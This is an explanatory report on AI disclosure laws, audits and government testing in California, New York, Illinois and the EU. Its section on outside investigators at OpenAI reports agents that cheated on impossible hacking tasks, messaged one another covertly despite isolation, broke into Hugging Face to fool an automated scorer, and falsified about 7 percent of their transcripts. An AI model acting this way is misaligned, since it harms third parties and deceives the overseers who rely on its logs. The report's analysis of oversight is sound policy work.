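Customers are also less likely to discipline an AI company than a restaurant. Diners protect their own health by avoiding a dirty restaurant, but OpenAI's customers lost nothing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. When the danger is to people other than customers, disclosure depends more on regulators, courts and insurers to act on it.

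### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. An H100 working at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, so about 29,000 of them would need 100 days to reach the threshold. At the same rate, the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 come to about 4 percent of the threshold.

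Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days;
- publish a report on each new model no later than its release, with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; and
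- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish a shorter report on each model, but the penalty clause names only large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

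The law defines catastrophic risk and critical incidents narrowly. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An incident is critical only if it causes such harm, if someone dies or is injured after a developer loses control of a model or its weights, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

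*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody and happened during a cyber test. The break-in at the Australian Medicare site probably falls outside the law's definition of a critical incident too. OpenAI took 29 days to report that break-in to the Australian government, nearly twice California's limit, but the limit applies only to critical incidents.

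Large developers must give the safety staff covered by SB 53's whistleblower protections an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must share those reports with directors every quarter. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, a product engineer who reports such a breach may now have protection that didn't exist when the framework was voluntary.

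### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It closely follows California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The table compares SB 53 with the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

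| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operated in New York |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having good reason to believe one occurred |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule that the state accepts |
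| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A statement of owners and contacts every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act |
| Power to add reporting rules | No general power | Held by a new state office |
| First public summary of incidents | Due January 2027 | Due January 2028 |

New York's 72-hour deadline prevents a company from investigating for weeks before it reports, the way OpenAI did in the Medicare case. The company has to report once it has reason to believe an incident occurred, and can correct the details later. But New York copied California's definition of an incident, so its stricter deadline applies to the same narrow set of events.

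The new office's power to add reporting rules could matter more than the deadline, because the office could ask for more information without another law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have longer to comply. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the basic duties. A developer must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on its model what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

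Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, must also test the models for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Releasing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties.

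The Act describes these duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

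The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to correct problems or withdraw the model, and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million.

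The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. A request does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

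In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

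A formal case would raise the question of whether the AI Act applies to a company's own tests. The Act exempts some research done before a product reaches the market, and the agents were in test environments when they escaped. But the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, so the exemption is a better defence for a model that a company has never released than for one already on sale.

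### What the laws have produced so far

Twelve companies had already published safety frameworks before SB 53, so the law did not create the practice. Its clearer contribution is to make a large developer's framework enforceable and to require it to cover subjects such as internal use. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework is one result of the law.

The public has learned less about incidents. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from its public records law. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first official summary of incidents as due on 1 January 2027. By law, the summary must be anonymous and aggregated. A low total could mean that developers had few accidents, but it could equally reflect the law's narrow definition of an incident.

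The best-known incidents of 2026 became public through company announcements, the press and the Australian government rather than through disclosure laws. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

The published documents give outsiders specific promises to check. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its Astra models. The group claims that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the omission could be illegal if the claim is right, whereas before 2026 it would only have broken a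 promise.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state can bring both claims without a disclosure law. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, and the company's published statements could become evidence on that point.

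OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request suggests that a major developer could accept stricter requirements, though a company that helps rewrite a law can also shape it in its own interest.

### Paper compliance

Critics argue that companies can satisfy these laws by publishing documents without changing what they do. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. It also penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

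The fines are small as well. At its annualised revenue in August 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. If the state detected one violation in 10, the expected penalty per violation would be at most $100,000, far less than the cost of delaying a major model.

Supporters can reply that critics can compare even a vague published framework with a rival's, and that a proven violation would also damage a company's reputation and help others sue. This is a reasonable defence of publication, but not of California's penalties. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter by itself, if the Commission is willing to impose it on American companies.

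### Security leaks and small companies

Developers worry that compulsory disclosure will help thieves and rivals. Both state laws let them redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This largely answers the objection, but outsiders have to trust the company's judgement unless an investigator asks for the full text. The confidential reports create a different risk, because a state office that collects accounts of developers' weaknesses is a target for attackers. Both laws require the offices to limit access to the reports on internal use.

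The American laws are unlikely to burden many small companies, since few can afford to run 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The thresholds are more likely to leave out companies that matter. Z.ai's models, for example, came within about six months of the best American ones, but the company earned too little in 2025 to count as a large developer in 2026, even if its models passed the compute threshold.

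California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. A threshold based on a model's tested abilities would cover more of the dangerous models, but a developer would not know before training whether the law would apply.

### Federal pre-emption

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Companies that want one national rule argue that 50 different state laws would be expensive to follow, and that a few states should not set policy for an industry that matters to the whole country.

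The first part of this argument is weak so far, because New York copied most of SB 53. A developer can write one framework for both states, though it has to meet two reporting deadlines and register in New York. The second part is about who should decide, and a federal law with equal or stronger duties would settle that while keeping the disclosures. A federal law that blocked state laws without replacing them would leave only voluntary commitments and laws not written for AI.

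CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. Such an order can direct federal lawyers to challenge those laws, but it can't repeal them. Attorney General Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

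Both state laws allow the responsible state office to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is about as strict as the state's own, or stricter, although New York would still require a copy of each report. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### Dangerous models remain legal

Under SB 53, a developer could publish a framework, report truthfully that its new model might help someone build a biological weapon, and still release the model, unless the release broke the company's own framework. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho after the Hugging Face attack that the narrower approach had been a mistake.

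Supporters of disclosure reply that legislators don't yet know which safeguards work, so a detailed rule could require the wrong ones. Reports from developers would help legislators write better rules later. That is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on regulators learning about the failures that matter. California's definition leaves out most of the failures of 2026, including break-ins that caused little damage but showed how agents escape.

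The EU has gone further by giving the Commission power to restrict or withdraw a model. To use that power well, the Commission needs to know whether a developer's account of its model is accurate. Even an honest account can be wrong if the developer has misjudged its own safeguards.

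## Audits, government testing and inspection

Outsiders can check a developer's account of its safeguards in three main ways, which differ in who checks, what evidence they can see and what they can do about a bad result.

| Form of oversight | Who looks | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private audit | A firm or nonprofit that the developer hires or invites | Whatever a contract or an audit law provides | Report what they find |
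| Government testing | State experts, such as those at AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States | Usually a model before its release, by agreement | Advise the developer and the government |
| Inspection | Officials with legal authority | Whatever the law lets them demand | Order changes or seek penalties |

The EU's AI Office comes closest to an inspectorate for frontier AI, because it can demand documents, evaluate a model and restrict its sale. American oversight still depends mostly on private audits and on tests that developers agree to.

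### What questioning a model can reveal

Anyone who can use a model can give it questions and tasks. The answers show what it can do, what it refuses and which tricks get past its safeguards.

These tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 typical requests and it handles all of them safely. At 95 percent confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as roughly three divided by the number of tests, or one in 1,000. If users sent a million such requests a day, the model could fail up to about 1,000 times a day. Attackers would see a higher failure rate, because they look for requests that the model handles unsafely.

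Other questions need evidence that often only the developer has:

- To find abilities that refusals hide, testers need a version of the model without its filters, or the weights, so that they can train it to stop refusing.
- To judge whether a high test score is genuine, they need to search the training data for the test questions.
- To explain why a model misbehaved, they need its training records and the reasoning it wrote before acting.
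- To find out whether a company followed its own safety policy, they need internal documents and interviews with staff.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor relied on the company's own claims.

| Level | What the auditors do | Recommended use |
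|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Match the best current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | A baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information and examine risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

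Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best, a definition that would include the leading Chinese models. They want auditors to examine whole companies, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI.

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not safety, so an AAL-2 audit could show quite reliably that a company's safeguards are poor.

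Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that test AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to take seriously the paper's proposal for an "auditor of auditors", which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the American body that has overseen the auditors of public companies since 2002.

### Outside investigators at OpenAI

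The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to the best-documented case of outsiders examining an AI incident from inside an AI company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research.

OpenAI had been testing its agents on hacking tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks could not be solved by the permitted method, and many agents given an impossible task began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

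The agents' written reasoning suggests that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90 percent of the 533 active on the message board at the time joined in.

If OpenAI had published the same numbers itself, readers would have had to trust its choice of evidence. The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked for more, and on their third visit received 1,196 that OpenAI had found with a broader search. They then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the activity on the message board. The extra visits led them to expand and revise their report substantially.

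They also found that agents had tampered with about 7 percent of the transcripts, leaving false records of what an agent had done. The cases they found were all small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Such tampering matters for every future audit of AI agents because auditors will rely on the same kind of log.

OpenAI's own report drew partly on this investigation, so comparing the two reports would not show what the company would have found or admitted without it.

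The terms of access left large gaps:

- OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, how training had produced the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would help.
- The investigators could not question the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, or search OpenAI's systems directly.
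- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It cut some context about how the research model was trained. The investigators were allowed to state whether any other cut affected their conclusions, and wrote that none did.
- There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the attackers. It made mistakes, and the investigators were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

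METR took no payment, but the analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. An outside group that had to buy the computing itself might not have been able to do the analysis.

The investigation therefore established much more about what the agents did than about whether it would happen again. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

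A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes, and a law requiring it after severe enough incidents. The NTSB can subpoena records and decides for itself what to ask, but it can't fine anyone. The NTSB is a good model for AI incidents because staff may speak more openly to investigators who don't impose penalties. Similar powers would also have let Wijk and colleagues examine the safeguards and the repairs.

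### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Even an auditor with full access may not report what it finds if it depends on the company for work. The best experiment on this problem concerns factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories have had to pay for an outside audit every year. The auditors measure pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator.

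Under the system's formal safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. But the factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

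Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around two cities and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
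- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more. Pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some factories under the old rules. The ordinary auditors reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did.

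| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke readings that colleges put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new ones. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from better auditors joining the scheme.

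About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old rules contributed to the difference. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings lowered the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

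The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest factories made most of the pollution cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Honest audits helped because factories had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in 10 in the year before the experiment.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, since they introduced them as a package. Reported pollution did jump when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus mattered. But the experiment covered one state and one kind of audit. Pollution is also easier to check with a second measurement than the quality of a company's safety decisions.

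### What Illinois will require

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the only state that requires independent audits of large frontier developers. Illinois defines a large developer the same way California and New York do. The audits are annual and start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

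Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own safety framework, and must assess the company's internal controls. A developer with a vague framework could still pass easily, because the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

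The law lets auditors see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may make them read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials can also ask for the report, but the developer may redact their copy too. A developer that fails to have an audit can owe up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation.

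The rules on independence are weaker. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. In other respects the Illinois system looks like the one that failed in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The developer |
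| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody routinely | Engineering colleges, for 20 percent | Nobody |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year | None |

Gujarat's old rules made a factory change its auditor after three years, but Illinois has no such limit. An Illinois auditor who writes a harsh report will receive the agreed fee but may not get next year's contract. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that points to the same danger. It compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

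Illinois could fix part of this by building on its law, which already charges large developers for the cost of administering it. Legislators could use a similar charge to pay auditors from a central fund, and the state could then assign the auditors.

It would be better for a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit than to repeat a fifth of the audits, as in Gujarat. There may be only about half a dozen large developers, so the Gujarat approach would mean repeating about one audit a year.

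### California's voluntary system

California has started with the auditors instead of the companies, through two bills Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also create procedures for suspending these organisations, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. The second, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

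SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the system as voluntary. The bill does give developers one incentive to get an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider the company's audit under the state's standards, though the audit doesn't settle the case. A developer that expects lawsuits might therefore buy an audit, but it would have good reason to look for a lenient auditor.

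Designated organisations can take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must report to the state each year on their methods and any relevant changes in funding. The report doesn't have to include what they found at any company.

The two states' laws could complement each other, since Illinois requires audits and California will vet auditors. But California's criteria are due the same day the Illinois audits begin, so the first Illinois auditors may not be designated by California.

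### Government testing before release

Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, and they can use classified information that a private auditor could not obtain. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, for example, has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought attackers could not use the flaws. CAISI combined them with a trick that misled the model, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute access that ordinary users lack, including versions of its system with some protections switched off, and received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses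 in its safeguards against biological misuse.

These are OpenAI's own accounts of successful cooperation, so they don't show how often testers find a problem that a company declines to fix. Neither institute has the legal power to demand a model or stop its release.

President Trump's June 2026 order didn't change this, since the 30 days of early access it encourages are voluntary. The more serious weakness is that the order covers only models being prepared for release. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not intended for release, so a developer could have followed the order and never shown the model to the government.

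A developer may also hesitate to volunteer bad news to CAISI, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which can restrict the developer's models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5. This power could also make companies take the tests more seriously. The government has a conflict of interest too, because it promotes the American AI industry and uses its products.

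Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make testing compulsory, but Congress has not passed it. The Energy Department would run the programme, and a developer that released an advanced model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine would have been less than 1 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in August 2026, so the bill would need much higher fines or a power to stop the release to deter a company of that size.

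### Evaluators and inspectors inside companies

Evaluators working inside a company could see models that it never plans to release. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators, and the flaw that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring suggests that this arrangement can work.

An evaluator embedded under this promise would be a strong check if they could choose what to examine, talk to any employee and publish without permission. If they saw only what the company selected, they could do little more than the investigators did in their first days at OpenAI. The company also shouldn't be able to end the arrangement because it dislikes a finding.

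Nuclear power has a stronger form of inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant, and the owner cannot choose or remove them. They watch daily work, so they can notice problems that a yearly visit would miss. An AI inspectorate could do the same at the few companies that train frontier models.

Inspectors who spend years with the same company can come to see things its way, which is one form of regulatory capture. Regulators usually limit this by moving inspectors between sites. An inspectorate might also struggle to hire enough people who understand the technology, because AI companies pay far more than governments do. Private auditors can pay more, but they depend on the companies they audit for business. A sensible compromise would be for officials to choose private experts, pay them from a common fund and use legal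 powers to get them the evidence they need.

### Whether good audits are possible yet

The most practical objection to audits is that few auditors are qualified. Illinois requires auditors to have relevant expertise and follow generally accepted standards, but Brundage and colleagues are still calling for an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors. Many people who understand frontier models work for developers, have done so, or hope to. The cooling-off periods Brundage and colleagues recommend between developer and auditing jobs would make auditors more independent but also scarcer.

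Auditing frontier developers would not take many people. The nuclear industry's inspection teams have about 20 members. If six developers each needed a team of that size, 120 people could audit them all at once. The lack of standards is a harder problem. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but experts don't yet agree on which results would show that a model is safe enough.

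Developers also fear leaks, because an auditor who visits several of them will learn secrets that rivals and foreign spies want. But companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and security testing firms. On-site audits reduce the risk, because the weights and the most sensitive records can stay on the developer's own computers. Restricting how auditors handle evidence is a better response to the remaining risk than denying them access to it.

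Better access for auditors doesn't solve the problem of false assurance. Customers and legislators may relax after hearing that a company has passed an audit, even if the auditor looked at very little. The old audits in Gujarat mostly wasted money because the regulator had stopped trusting the reports and barely reviewed them, but a bad audit that people believe could do more harm.

Even a good audit can go out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and treat the conclusion as void once any of those assumptions no longer holds. They also want new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Illinois requires only one audit a year, so a developer could pass an audit in January, release a much more capable model in February, and not face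 another audit until the following year.
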